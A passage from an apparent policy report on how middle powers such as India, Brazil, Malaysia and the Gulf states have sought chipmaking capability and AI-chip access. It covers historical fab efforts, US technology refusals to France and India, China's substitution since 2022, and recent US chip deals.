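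SCL lost most of the 1990s to the fire and the slow rebuilding, but these don't explain why it made so few chips before 1989. It became a supplier to the armed forces and the space programme, and in 2006 the government moved it to the Department of Space. Mittal and Bhandari (2025) describe a plan to modernise the plant. In 2025 the prime minister presented one of its space processors as the first "made-in-India" chip.

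India also offered incentives for private fabs in 2007 and approved two in 2014, but no company built one. Jaswinder Ahuja, who runs Cadence's Indian business, told ThePrint that the early policies expected companies to pay for everything, and that later ones mostly reimbursed them afterwards. Software companies were growing fast with far less capital. Jairam Ramesh, a former minister, said their success was one reason the government felt no urgency about fabs.

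### Brazil: a reserved market without a chip industry

Brazil began with computers, and in 1977 it reserved the market for small machines for Brazilian-owned companies. In October 1984 Congress passed a law that kept the policy in place until 1992. Brazilian companies had 23% of the country's information technology sales in 1979, and foreign companies, chiefly IBM and Burroughs, had the rest. Over the next ten years the Brazilian companies' revenue grew from $190 million to $4.2 billion, and their share rose to 59%. The number of university-trained staff across the whole industry grew sixfold, to about 24,000.

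Buyers paid for most of this. Luzio and Greenstein (1995) found that Brazilian microcomputers improved quickly but remained three to five years behind those sold abroad in value for money. They estimated that protection cost buyers nearly 20% of what the country spent on microcomputers.

The rules were also very hard to enforce. The agency in charge had only a few dozen professionals to check that each new product from hundreds of companies was really a Brazilian design. Companies that copied foreign machines, or secretly licensed them, often did better than those that obeyed the rules and paid for their own research. Exposing the cheats would have made the policy look bad and angered its supporters. From 1985 the Reagan administration added pressure by threatening to retaliate against Brazilian exports.

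Brazil turned to chips only in the mid-1980s, by which time no Brazilian company could afford to enter the industry. The government promised large subsidies, and the big electronics groups bought ageing plants from Texas Instruments and Philips. Then inflation soared, and neither the state nor the companies could pay for a modern fab. The government let the reserved market expire in 1992. It tried again in 2008 with a state chipmaker, Ceitec, whose products included ear tags for cattle. The government ordered Ceitec's closure in 2020, but the next government reversed the order.

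Scholars disagree about how harshly to judge this record. Batista (2010), in *The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil*, uses exports as the test and calls Brazil's reputation for this kind of policy "dreadful". Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, credits the Brazilian government with drawing banks and industrial groups into computing and holding back foreign companies for more than a decade. Evans points to one success, Brazilian banking systems, which by 1988 cost about 30% less than comparable foreign ones. Brazil's big banks owned several of the computer makers and told them exactly what the banks needed. That is a good result for a reserved market, but the companies achieved it by designing systems around imported chips.

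### Malaysia: 50 years of assembly

Intel opened an assembly plant on the Malaysian island of Penang in 1972, and other American, Japanese and European companies followed. The government offered tax breaks, a free-trade zone and English-speaking workers. Malaysia now does about 13% of the world's chip assembly and testing. The policy cost the state little and is one of the most successful chip policies anywhere, measured by exports and jobs.

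Few of these companies made wafers in Malaysia, so around 2000 the Malaysian authorities paid for two foundries themselves. Silterra, owned by the national investment fund, licensed its process from the American company LSI Logic. 1st Silicon, in the state of Sarawak, got its process from Sharp of Japan. Neither made steady profits. 1st Silicon merged with the German company X-FAB in 2006. Silterra had cost more than $1 billion to build, and in 2021 the national fund sold it for about $65 million to a Malaysian company and a Chinese investment fund.

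The German company Infineon has built large fabs in Malaysia for power chips. Malaysian engineers work there, but Infineon decides what the fabs make. After half a century in the industry, Malaysia has no company that can make an advanced processor.

### Why some countries caught up

Evans compared the computer industries of India, Brazil and South Korea in the 1970s and 1980s. He traces their results to the officials in charge, who need to be competent and united enough to refuse favours to companies, but close enough to know what those companies can do. He argues that South Korea had this combination, which he calls "embedded autonomy", while Indian officials kept their distance from business and Brazil's ministries fought one another.

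These differences led to different policies. South Korea's government first helped private companies enter the industry, then kept pushing them to make products that were harder to produce. India's government preferred to make electronics in state companies, and required private ones to get a licence before increasing output. Brazil's government was good at attracting new companies, but policing them then took up the time of its few officials. All three countries protected their industries from imports, but South Korea opened its market for personal computers in 1987, about seven years after local production began. By then its companies were exporting.

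Some of Evans's best evidence is on research spending. In 1970 South Korea, India and Brazil each spent less than 0.5% of national income on research. By 1987 South Korea spent 1.9%, India 1.0% and Brazil 0.6%. The number of Korean companies with their own research laboratory rose from one to 604. In Brazil, the number of companies that reported research spending on their tax returns hardly changed between 1976 and 1985.

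Three countries are too few to show how much of this was due to the officials. The chaebol's wealth and the US–Japan agreement would have helped Samsung under a less capable government too. Korean agencies also made expensive mistakes. ETRI spent years on a minicomputer that was out of date when it was finished, and the national pension system's software had so many faults that the health ministry went back to an IBM mainframe.

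Mathews and Cho's *Tiger Technology* (2000) puts more weight on foreign technology. It argues that the East Asian latecomers tried to spread existing knowledge faster rather than invent much, first bringing it from abroad to their own institutions and then passing it from one local company to the next. Taiwan fits this account very well, since ITRI took in RCA's process and passed it on to UMC and TSMC. SCL licensed American technology too, but the knowledge mostly stayed in Mohali because India had almost no other chipmakers to receive it. Goldberg (2024), in *Taiwan, South Korea's model industrial policy*, likewise attributes the two countries' success to knowledge that crossed borders, and argues that government support alone could not have achieved it.

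The six cases allow a rough check on these explanations:

| Case | Licensed foreign technology | Had to compete for customers abroad | Who bore the losses | Reached the leading edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, VLSI project | Yes, in earlier decades | Yes | Private companies | Yes, in the 1980s |
| South Korea, Samsung | Yes | Yes | A private company | Yes, by the early 1990s |
| Taiwan, TSMC | Yes | Yes | State, Philips and private investors | Yes, around 2018 |
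| India, SCL | Yes | No | The state | No |
| Brazil, reserved market | Only with permission | No | Private companies and buyers | No |
| Malaysia, Silterra | Yes | Yes | The state | No |

SCL and Silterra both had licensed technology, so that was evidently not enough. Competition for foreign customers looks more important, but Silterra had that too. Silterra is the most useful comparison for TSMC because both were foundries with heavy state funding, an imported process and customers abroad. But TSMC opened when almost nobody else offered foundry services, and its engineers had ten years of practice. Silterra started production in 2001, when TSMC already had the customers, the experience and the money to cut prices. Timing probably explains a good part of the difference, and India is starting a quarter of a century after Silterra.

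### How much the record can tell India

People study Taiwan and South Korea because they succeeded. Hardly anyone outside Malaysia writes about 1st Silicon, and India's two unbuilt fabs left little to study. A list of every government that planned a chip industry would include many more failures, so the success rate among the famous cases is a poor guide to India's chances. The failures also shared several of the winners' supposed advantages. SCL, for example, recruited Indian scientists from Silicon Valley, much as Taiwan recruited Chang.

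All the winners also had American consent. RCA and Micron were free to license their technology to Taiwan and South Korea, and AMI got its export licence for India within weeks of the cabinet's decision. The US government saw these countries as friendly or harmless. Its attitude to Japan changed once Japanese companies began to beat American ones, and South Korea gained from this. None of the six cases therefore shows what a country can do without US consent.

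India has that consent today for the kind of fab it is building. A licence for a leading-edge process would be much harder to get, mainly for commercial reasons. RCA agreed to license its technology when it was leaving the business, and Micron when it needed cash. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are in neither position, and each would be training a competitor. Such a deal is possible, since IBM licensed its 2-nanometre process to Rapidus, but IBM no longer runs its own fabs and can't teach a customer mass production. The US government could also block a licence, which it had less reason to do in 1980.

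Then there is the cost. TSMC's founding capital of $210 million is worth about $610 million in today's money. A leading-edge fab now costs around $20 billion:

$20,000,000,000 ÷ $610,000,000 ≈ 33

India is also far richer now, which makes up for some of the increase. SCL's $70 million was about 0.04% of India's national income in 1980. A $20 billion fab would be about 0.5% today, roughly 13 times the share. India would also have to spend a similar amount again a few years later to keep up. SCL fell behind in the 1990s because the government took nine years over one round of investment.

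### Which lessons still apply

The Dholera fab has a better chance than SCL had because it follows the East Asian pattern in several ways. Tata has licensed a working process from an experienced foundry, as ITRI did, and is starting with old technology that its engineers can learn on. It is also a private company with plenty of other businesses, so it can survive some bad years.

The weak point is the subsidy for Tata's fab. India's central and state governments are paying about 70% of the cost, so Tata has less to lose than Samsung had, and officials will find it awkward to admit it if the fab does badly. The Korean government released its loans as companies made progress. India could similarly tie part of its support for the next fab to yields, or to orders from customers who are free to buy elsewhere. Foreign orders would be the most convincing evidence of progress, since no Indian ministry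 can arrange them.

Brazil's experience is a strong argument against forcing anyone to buy the planned Indian GPU. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every two years, so a lag of three to five years would leave Indian AI companies one or two generations behind their foreign competitors. A guaranteed government order is a safer way to help. South Korea did this in the early 1980s by buying locally made computers for schools, though it also restricted imports then.

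Evans also found evidence in India that favours design over manufacturing. Indian companies that assembled personal computers from imported kits in the 1980s often had negative value added, because the kits cost more than finished machines. Yet in 1986 the Indian company Wipro had a prototype computer using Intel's newest processor only two months after the American company Compaq. India's advantage was its engineers, even when its wages were among the lowest in the world. However, Wipro could buy its processor from Intel, while an Indian GPU team would have to design the processor itself.

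The time East Asian chipmakers took to catch up is the least reliable part of the record. Samsung caught up in memory within about ten years, but it was making a standard product that any computer maker could use, and it could outspend competitors who were losing money. A maker of AI processors also has to win over software developers. Taiwan's path is closer to India's. If Tata, which licensed its first process in 2024, took as long as Taiwan did, it might reach the leading edge in the 2060s.

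## What countries did when they were refused technology before

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan built their chip industries with American consent, but France and India were sometimes refused technology. The United States denied both countries large computers, and in the 1990s it pressed Russia not to teach India how to build a rocket engine. The pressure over the engine backfired, because India responded by building its own. People often say the same of the computer refusals, but this is only partly true for India and mostly untrue for France.

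### France: large computers for nuclear weapons

In April 1964, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* barred US agencies from helping France develop nuclear warheads or the missiles to carry them. The ban included equipment sales that would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of the French programme. Two computer sales were soon in doubt. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, asked in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* whether blocking them would slow the French enough to justify interfering with trade. He wanted to think further about the computers, but urged quick approval of a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235, which the United States had promised in an earlier agreement.

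The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) was interested in the largest new machines from Control Data and IBM, but Washington refused an export licence in May 1965, according to the historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn in *Les supercalculateurs* (2013).

French weapons scientists had computers despite the refusal. Pierre Billaud directed their main design laboratory from 1962 to 1966. Billaud and Journé (2008), in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, recall that it already had powerful American machines, including an IBM Stretch, one of the fastest computers of the early 1960s. Some of Billaud's colleagues wanted to devote all the laboratory's computing power to a new simulation program. Billaud thought they were missing an idea, and blames the slow progress largely on a lack of support from the French government. France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

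By then the embargo had also loosened. In October 1966 the French and US finance ministers, Michel Debré and Henry Fowler, agreed that the CEA's civil side could buy large American computers if its weapons division did not. The civil side received a Control Data 6600 a year later and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. Mounier-Kuhn notes that in 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States.

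The French government launched the Plan Calcul, its programme for a national computer industry, in 1966. Its reasons included the refusal and General Electric's takeover of Bull, France's biggest computer maker, in 1964. The government wanted private industry to run the programme, but *Plan Calcul* (2022) shows from the archives that the government ended up as funder, entrepreneur and customer. It created a company, CII, to make mainly mid-range business computers. Plans for a very large machine, the P4, stayed vague. CII's Iris 80 was roughly level with IBM's mid-range 360/60, so the Plan Calcul never produced a substitute for the machine France had been refused.

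France gave up the attempt after nearly nine years and approved CII's merger with Honeywell Bull, the French subsidiary of an American company, as Time reported. The weapons division was still trying to buy an American computer, the Control Data 7600. It had placed an order after encouraging signals from Washington, but U.S. officials were reluctant to license the sale because the 1964 policy still stood. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt set out ways around the policy in 1975 and noted that IBM would object if permission went only to its competitor.

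In May 1976, Henry Kissinger recommended approving the sale in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that the French programme was so advanced that a refusal would only slow it somewhat, and that a sale could win French cooperation on military matters and nuclear exports. He wrote that the French, if refused, might try to combine several of the less powerful US computers they already had. He did not mention any French computer. President Ford told the French president that month, "I have made the decision," according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

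The weapons division did use the Iris 80. In a memoir published by the Paris Observatory laboratory LESIA, a French astronomer recalls using one there during military service in 1980 and 1981. By then the division also had Control Data supercomputers.

### India: a smaller Cray and a home-made alternative

India tried to buy a Cray X-MP supercomputer in the mid-1980s to improve its weather forecasts. In the popular version of what followed, as told by the Indian news site The Better India, the United States refused, India built the PARAM 8000 from off-the-shelf components by 1991, and an American newspaper ran the headline "Denied supercomputer, Angry India does it!"

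The US government refused to sell India the two-processor Cray supercomputer it wanted but allowed the sale of a single-processor model, which DQWeek's *The Supercomputer Commodity* identifies as the X-MP/14. The machine went to the national weather forecasting centre near Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it came with strict conditions and stayed under direct US guard until 1994. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, gives "delays" in getting the Cray as the main reason India started its own supercomputer programme in 1987.

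A later refusal, of a $10 million Cray supercomputer to an Indian research institute, was more complete. In March 1993 the Washington Post reported that the machine was sitting unwanted in Cray's Wisconsin factory, and blamed fears about nuclear weapons. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reproduces part of the report.

The government set up its computing laboratory, C-DAC, in 1988 and gave it a target of 1 gigaflops (a billion calculations a second) at peak. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* says it delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991 after 300 person-years of work. C-DAC's engineers did not try to build one very fast processor, as Cray did. They connected up to 256 transputers, which were ordinary processors from the British company Inmos. Each could do about 4 million calculations a second:

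256 × 4,000,000 ≈ 1,000,000,000

The Cray that India had received had a peak speed roughly a quarter of PARAM's. But PARAM's transputers spent much of their time waiting for data from one another, and real programs usually ran at 0.1 to 0.2 gigaflops. PARAM was therefore a fair match for the small Cray on work that programmers could split into many parts. Cray's Y-MP of 1988 had a peak of about 2.7 gigaflops, so PARAM was not the world's second-fastest computer, despite the claim in some Indian accounts.

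*Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) circulated a summary of the Washington Post's argument that the US refusal to sell India a Cray had created a competitor who could sell to any country trying to build a bomb. C-DAC, that competitor, had sold 30 PARAM machines by late 1996, four of them abroad, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*. By then the US government had relaxed its controls and Cray was selling in India again. PARAM was probably only a small part of the reason. The Clinton administration relaxed the rules for most of the world in 1995 because manufacturers in many countries, including C-DAC, a small one, could now build fast computers from common processors.

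Indian supercomputer developers were unhappy about Cray's return, and they had reason to be. Feldman (2018), in *India Installs Multi-Petaflop Supercomputers at Two Weather and Climate Centers*, reported that India's two fastest machines were both Crays. One was at the weather centre that had received the X-MP/14.

### India: 20 years to a rocket engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which have to be kept extremely cold. It gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines do, so a rocket with one in its upper stage can carry a much heavier satellite to a high orbit. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) had no such engine in the 1980s. In January 1991 it signed a Rs 235 crore contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for two engines and the technology to make more.

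The US government objected that Russian cryogenic engine technology could help India build long-range missiles. India replied that cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles because crews must fuel them shortly before launch. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on both ISRO, India's space agency, and Glavkosmos, the Russian supplier. Russia needed American money and goodwill, and in July 1993 it agreed to withhold the technology.

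Russia could still sell finished engines. Under the revised deal, ISRO received seven upper stages ready to fly and launched six of them between 2001 and 2010. Its engineers had also worked with the Russian designers before the contract changed, so they already had some knowledge to build on. But India lost the right to be taught how to manufacture the engine, and manufacturing knowledge usually takes the longest to replace.

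ISRO began its own cryogenic project in 1994. Late that year, police arrested two of its scientists on spying charges that investigators later found to be false, which may have slowed the project. The engine first ran on a test stand in 2000. On its first flight, in April 2010, a fuel pump stopped almost immediately and the rocket fell into the sea. The second attempt succeeded on 5 January 2014, more than 20 years after Russia withdrew the technology.

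India's engine was a good substitute for the Russian one, with slightly more thrust and about 2% less efficiency. ISRO has since built a larger cryogenic engine of a different design, which first flew in 2017. This is the best example supporting the view that being refused technology makes a country self-reliant, though India had to fly Russian engines until its own was ready.

The US government eased its restrictions before the new engine worked. In January 2011, nine months after the failed flight, it took the ISRO centre developing the engine off the Entity List. Relations had improved greatly since the two countries' civil nuclear agreement of 2008. In July 2025 the same type of rocket, with its Indian engine, launched a radar satellite that NASA and ISRO had built together.

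### China since 2022

China is trying to replace foreign chips, which it needs by the million. In *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls*, Bhandari (2023) argued that export controls hurt more than tariffs because buyers usually cannot find a substitute. Bhandari also judged China's chip efforts mostly unsuccessful despite several multibillion-dollar rounds of investment. The argument about export controls still holds for most countries, but the assessment of China is out of date.

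China, like India with its rocket engine, already had some capability to build on. Huawei had designed AI chips before 2022, though TSMC made them. The Chinese foundry SMIC could already make chips at about 7 nanometres without EUV machines by using older lithography machines to print the finest layers in several passes, which costs more and wastes more chips. The American refusal was also only partial. Nvidia sold China weaker versions of its chips for most of the period, and Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory and bought foreign chipmaking machines while they could.

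China also had resources that no middle power can match:

- **Spending:** In 2024 companies in China spent about $50 billion on chipmaking machines, nearly four times the whole budget of India's Semicon 2.0. The third round of the national chip fund, set up that May, added about $47 billion of capital.
- **Engineers:** Huawei alone had more than 110,000 research and development staff in 2024 and spent about $25 billion on their work.
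- **A home market:** Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other companies buy AI chips in huge numbers, and the Chinese government can push them towards domestic ones. It has told data centres that receive state money to use Chinese chips.

India comes closest on engineers, but most of its chip designers work for foreign companies. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have the money but neither of the other two.

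Even so, China has not caught up. Huawei's roadmap schedules the Ascend 950DT for the last quarter of 2026 and gives it a speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore:

1,000 × 8 = 8,000

The Huawei 950DT's total processing performance (TPP) is about half that of Nvidia's H100 and less than a quarter of the B200's. It is also below the roughly 12,500 of Huawei's earlier 910C, which joins two large dies and benefited from TSMC's manufacturing and imported memory. The 950DT uses memory that Huawei developed itself, and it moves data in and out of that memory slightly faster than an H100 does. That will help when running models, where memory is often the bottleneck. Huawei does not plan to match the H100's TPP until the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, about five years after the H100 went on sale in 2022.

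Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips and has more total computing power than Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, but it uses about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so its companies can accept the higher consumption more easily than companies in most other countries.

Production is a bigger constraint. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some industry analysts thought the number would be several times higher, partly because Huawei could use its stockpiles. By the BIS estimate, Huawei made fewer chips that year than Nvidia has agreed to supply to South Korea. Chinese companies have also kept renting Nvidia chips abroad.

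Huawei's AI chips, China's substitute for Nvidia's, probably did help to change US policy. When the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to China again in July 2025, officials argued that keeping Chinese developers on American chips would stop Huawei from taking the whole market. Nvidia's lobbying and the US-China trade talks also mattered. In December 2025, President Trump said the much stronger H200 could be sold to China too. A middle power could hardly use the same argument, because Washington does not fear that Brazilian or Malaysian chips will displace American ones in the world market.

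### Could a middle power replace AI chips?

India succeeded with its rocket engine partly because it needed so few. It could afford to make each one almost by hand, and a high price did not matter much because the state was paying. PARAM's builders needed more parts but could buy them ready-made. AI chips are less suitable on both counts:

| Item to replace | Number needed | Source of the key parts | Time to a comparable substitute |
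|---|---|---|---|
| France's large computers | A few | France attempted only smaller machines | Never built |
| India's Cray | About 30 sold in five years | Ordinary British processors | 3 years |
| India's cryogenic engine | About one a year | Mostly made in India | 20 years |
| China's AI chips | Hundreds of thousands a year at least | Chinese fabs, with many foreign machines | More than 4 years so far |
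| AI chips for India's public programme | About 38,000 to 45,000 | Foreign foundries and memory makers | No substitute yet |

Cost also matters more with AI chips than it did with rocket engines. If an Indian engine delayed a launch or made it more expensive, that was mainly a problem for the government. An Indian AI company that pays three times as much for compute will lose customers to foreign companies using Nvidia's chips, unless the government covers the difference every year.

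A country could still try to copy PARAM by connecting many weaker chips. To match DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s with chips just under the main US threshold of 4,800 TPP, a builder would need:

2,048 × 15,800 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 6,700 chips

This is only about three times as many chips, but BIS anticipated the workaround and since 2023 has also controlled weaker chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area. The chips that remain uncontrolled would use more electricity and, like the transputers, would lose time exchanging data. They would also mostly come from the same American designers and the same foundry in Taiwan, so BIS could cut off the supply by lowering the threshold. India, by contrast, had bought PARAM's processors from a British company that welcomed the business.

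Then there is the pace of change. The Russian cryogenic engine was a 1960s design for the Soviet moon programme, and a close equivalent was still useful in 2014. The TPP of Nvidia's leading chips more than doubled between the H100 and the B200, about two years apart. If it merely doubled every two years, a country that took 20 years to match today's best chip would end up with one about 1,000 times less powerful than the best then on sale:

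2^10 = 1,024

A government could still replace a small part of its compute by combining weaker chips and paying a large electricity bill, much as the French weapons division might have combined its less powerful American computers. This could work for weather forecasting, code-breaking or weapons research on the scale of the machine India has ordered for Delhi, but it would not supply enough compute for Reliance's planned site at Jamnagar.

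For their larger needs, France and India gained more from waiting and diplomacy than from their substitutes. Both kept buying less capable or finished versions of what they had been refused, and each eventually got better terms when the United States wanted its cooperation on something else. France waited 11 years for its weapons computer, and an AI company could not wait nearly that long for chips. A government that expects to need American goodwill therefore has good reason to seek it before being refused.

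## Aligning with the United States: what is asked and what is given

A government that wants American goodwill on AI chips can negotiate a chip deal, accept export control clauses in a trade agreement, buy through the American AI Exports Program, or join Pax Silica. Only the chip deals have given importers a stated number of chips or an exemption from licences. The United States has also asked for the most in return for these deals. The UAE has given up Chinese suppliers, promised large investments in the United States, and may hand majority ownership of its main AI company to Americans.

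| Arrangement | What the importer takes on | What the United States gives | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE chip deal | Investment in US data centres, security conditions | Licence-free chips for approved recipients | BIS can rewrite its rule; G42's approval expires in April 2027 |
| American AI Exports Program | Payment for a package of US technology | Loans and other help for the sale | Depends on the contract |
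| Malaysia's trade agreement | Cooperation with US export controls | Limits on tariffs | The US can end it if Malaysia signs certain other trade deals |
| India's trade framework | Lower tariffs on US goods, cooperation on export controls | Lower tariffs, more trade in GPUs | Either side can change its commitments if the other changes its tariffs |
| Pax Silica | A stated intention to use trusted suppliers | A stated effort to provide access to AI technology | It has no binding terms |

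### The UAE: from Chinese suppliers to American owners

G42, the UAE's main AI company, used to buy equipment from Huawei and invest in Chinese technology companies. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. American officials worried that chips sold to G42 would end up helping China. In December 2023, weeks after new US rules required licences for the UAE's AI chip orders, G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Early in 2024, G42's investment fund sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

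Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April in return for a minority stake and a board seat, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. After working out the terms with both governments, the two companies also signed a binding agreement on security and on who could use the technology. Washington could therefore hold an American company responsible for what happened in Abu Dhabi.

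In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced a wider technology agreement and the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to press reports, the UAE would be able to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres in the UAE would get the rest. The UAE promised to match its own data centres with investment in the United States.

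The licences that followed covered far fewer chips. Microsoft measured its shipments in A100s, an older Nvidia chip with a TPP of 4,992. The table converts Microsoft's figures to H100s, on the assumption that the newer GB300 chips have the same TPP as the B200, about 36,000.

| UAE chips | Number | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| Already in Microsoft's UAE data centres, November 2025 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | 6,800 H100s |
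| Further shipments licensed to Microsoft, September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | 19,100 H100s |
| Authorised for G42, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 80,000 H100s |
| Reported plan for each year | Up to 500,000 advanced chips | 1.1 million H100s |

The first three rows add up to about 9% of one year's planned imports. The first 200 megawatts of the campus, due in 2026, would hold about 90,000 Blackwell GPUs if G42 packed them as densely as Epoch AI expects at Reliance's site in Jamnagar. G42's 35,000 GPUs would fill less than half of that capacity, but they were worth about twice India's public stock of GPUs.

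The number of licences stopped being a useful measure in July 2026, when BIS let approved recipients in the UAE import AI chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists these recipients as the UAE's government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The government's approval does not cover state-owned companies. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the US Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

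The approved companies still have to check their customers. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that every end user must be on the list, as well as the company receiving the chips. Neither the UAE nor the US government publishes a running total of chips delivered, so the clearest public figure is still Microsoft's from 2025, which gives little indication of how many chips G42 has received since July.

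G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become US companies. If they miss the deadline, their approval expires and they have to apply again. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that G42 plans to have mostly American owners. The UAE government, which originally wanted a national AI champion, would then have most of its compute in companies that answer to the US government. It would still have the data centres, the jobs and probably a large shareholding, but less control over the chips.

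It is hard to tell which of the UAE's concessions mattered most. BIS's stated reasons include more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, the UAE's own export controls, and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the decision to Iran and to the revenue it would bring American companies. According to The Jerusalem Post, UAE officials had lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House after the war began. The timing suggests that the break with Chinese suppliers made licences possible, while the war helped remove the licence requirement. A country that could offer only a break with Chinese suppliers should expect less.

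The deal could also prove fragile. Some critics doubt that the UAE can keep its data centres secure. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of Congress, said the deal might be an illegal "pay-to-play scheme" because of financial ties between Tahnoon and President Trump. The White House denies any conflict of interest. A later administration could use the accusation, fair or not, to reopen the terms. BIS put the July rule into force immediately and without public comment, and it could reverse the rule the same way.

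### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia took a similar route with Humain, a state-owned AI company launched in May 2025. Humain said it would not buy Huawei equipment, and the kingdom promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain, the same number as for G42, subject to security and reporting requirements. Humain planned to install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, so the authorisation covered about 6% of its plan.

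Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the UAE's approved list, so its chip orders still need licences. Money and a promise to avoid Huawei were evidently not enough to end this requirement, although they may have made licences easier to get.

The newest deal is with Qatar, which is outside the eight countries considered here but shows what Washington now offers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes exports worth tens of billions of dollars. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that 300,000 chips were approved on 23 November, of which up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centres in Qatar. The American share in the UAE's plan of May 2025 was four-fifths. A government negotiating a chip deal should ask how many of the chips its own companies and researchers will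 be able to use, because the announced total may be several times larger.

These deals also tie the Gulf's plans to one supplier. After Nvidia's chief executive resigned, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) warned that upheaval at the company could complicate both the Abu Dhabi campus and Saudi Arabia's data centres. Nvidia reinstated him within two weeks, but neither Gulf government had any influence over the outcome.

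### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Under the order, groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages to sell abroad, combining AI chips, data centre equipment, cloud services, models, security and applications. If the government selects a package, the sellers can get federal help such as loans, loan guarantees and technical assistance. A country with little money or experience could get a working AI system faster by buying a package than by buying each part separately.

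The order also requires the packages to comply with US export controls, so the programme gives the buyer no exemption. If a Malaysian company bought a package and took delivery of the chips itself, the seller would still need a licence under the November 2026 rule. The programme is better suited to financing a purchase that US officials already support than to changing their position on a country.

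Buyers also have to consider how easily they could switch suppliers later. Replacing one brand of server is fairly simple, but a ministry that runs its health records on an American cloud, with an American model and applications built for both, would need years to switch. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, presented the American stack as a way to gain sovereignty. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that he urged countries to seek strategic autonomy without aiming for complete self-sufficiency. But a country gains little autonomy from an American package unless the contract lets it keep its data, change models and go on using the equipment if relations with Washington deteriorate.

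### Malaysia's trade agreement of October 2025

Malaysia signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States on 26 October 2025, accepting some of the broadest export control terms of any importer. It agreed to align with US export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them by selling what American companies could not. If the United States restricts trade with another country on security grounds, Malaysia is expected to take steps with an equivalent effect. The Malaysian government told critics at home that this clause applied only to concerns both countries shared.

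In return, the United States kept its general tariff on Malaysian goods at 19% and exempted more than 1,700 products. It did not promise any AI chips. The agreement lets the United States withdraw and restore the higher tariff it announced in April 2025 if Malaysia signs a new trade deal with a country that threatens essential US interests.

Both benefits soon looked less valuable. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind these tariffs did not authorise them, so Malaysia had made promises in return for relief from an unlawful tariff. The administration has since turned to other tariff laws. Then, in November, BIS imposed a licence requirement for AI chips on Malaysia, even though Malaysia had promised to help with export controls.

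BIS may have decided that Malaysia was promising more than it could deliver, since Malaysia's trade minister was still asking Washington in December for the names of Nvidia's local importers. Or the agreement may not have influenced BIS, because trade agreements and chip rules come from different parts of the US government. Either way, a country that wants access to chips would be wise to get that access written into its trade agreement.

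### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica began with a declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the first signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The European Commission announced in June that it had signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

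NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the declaration, whose verbs are mostly "affirm", "recognize", "seek" and "encourage". The declaration sets no quantities or deadlines and has no procedure for settling disputes or leaving. On chips, members say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology. They do not define a trusted partner, so signing the declaration does not by itself make a country one.

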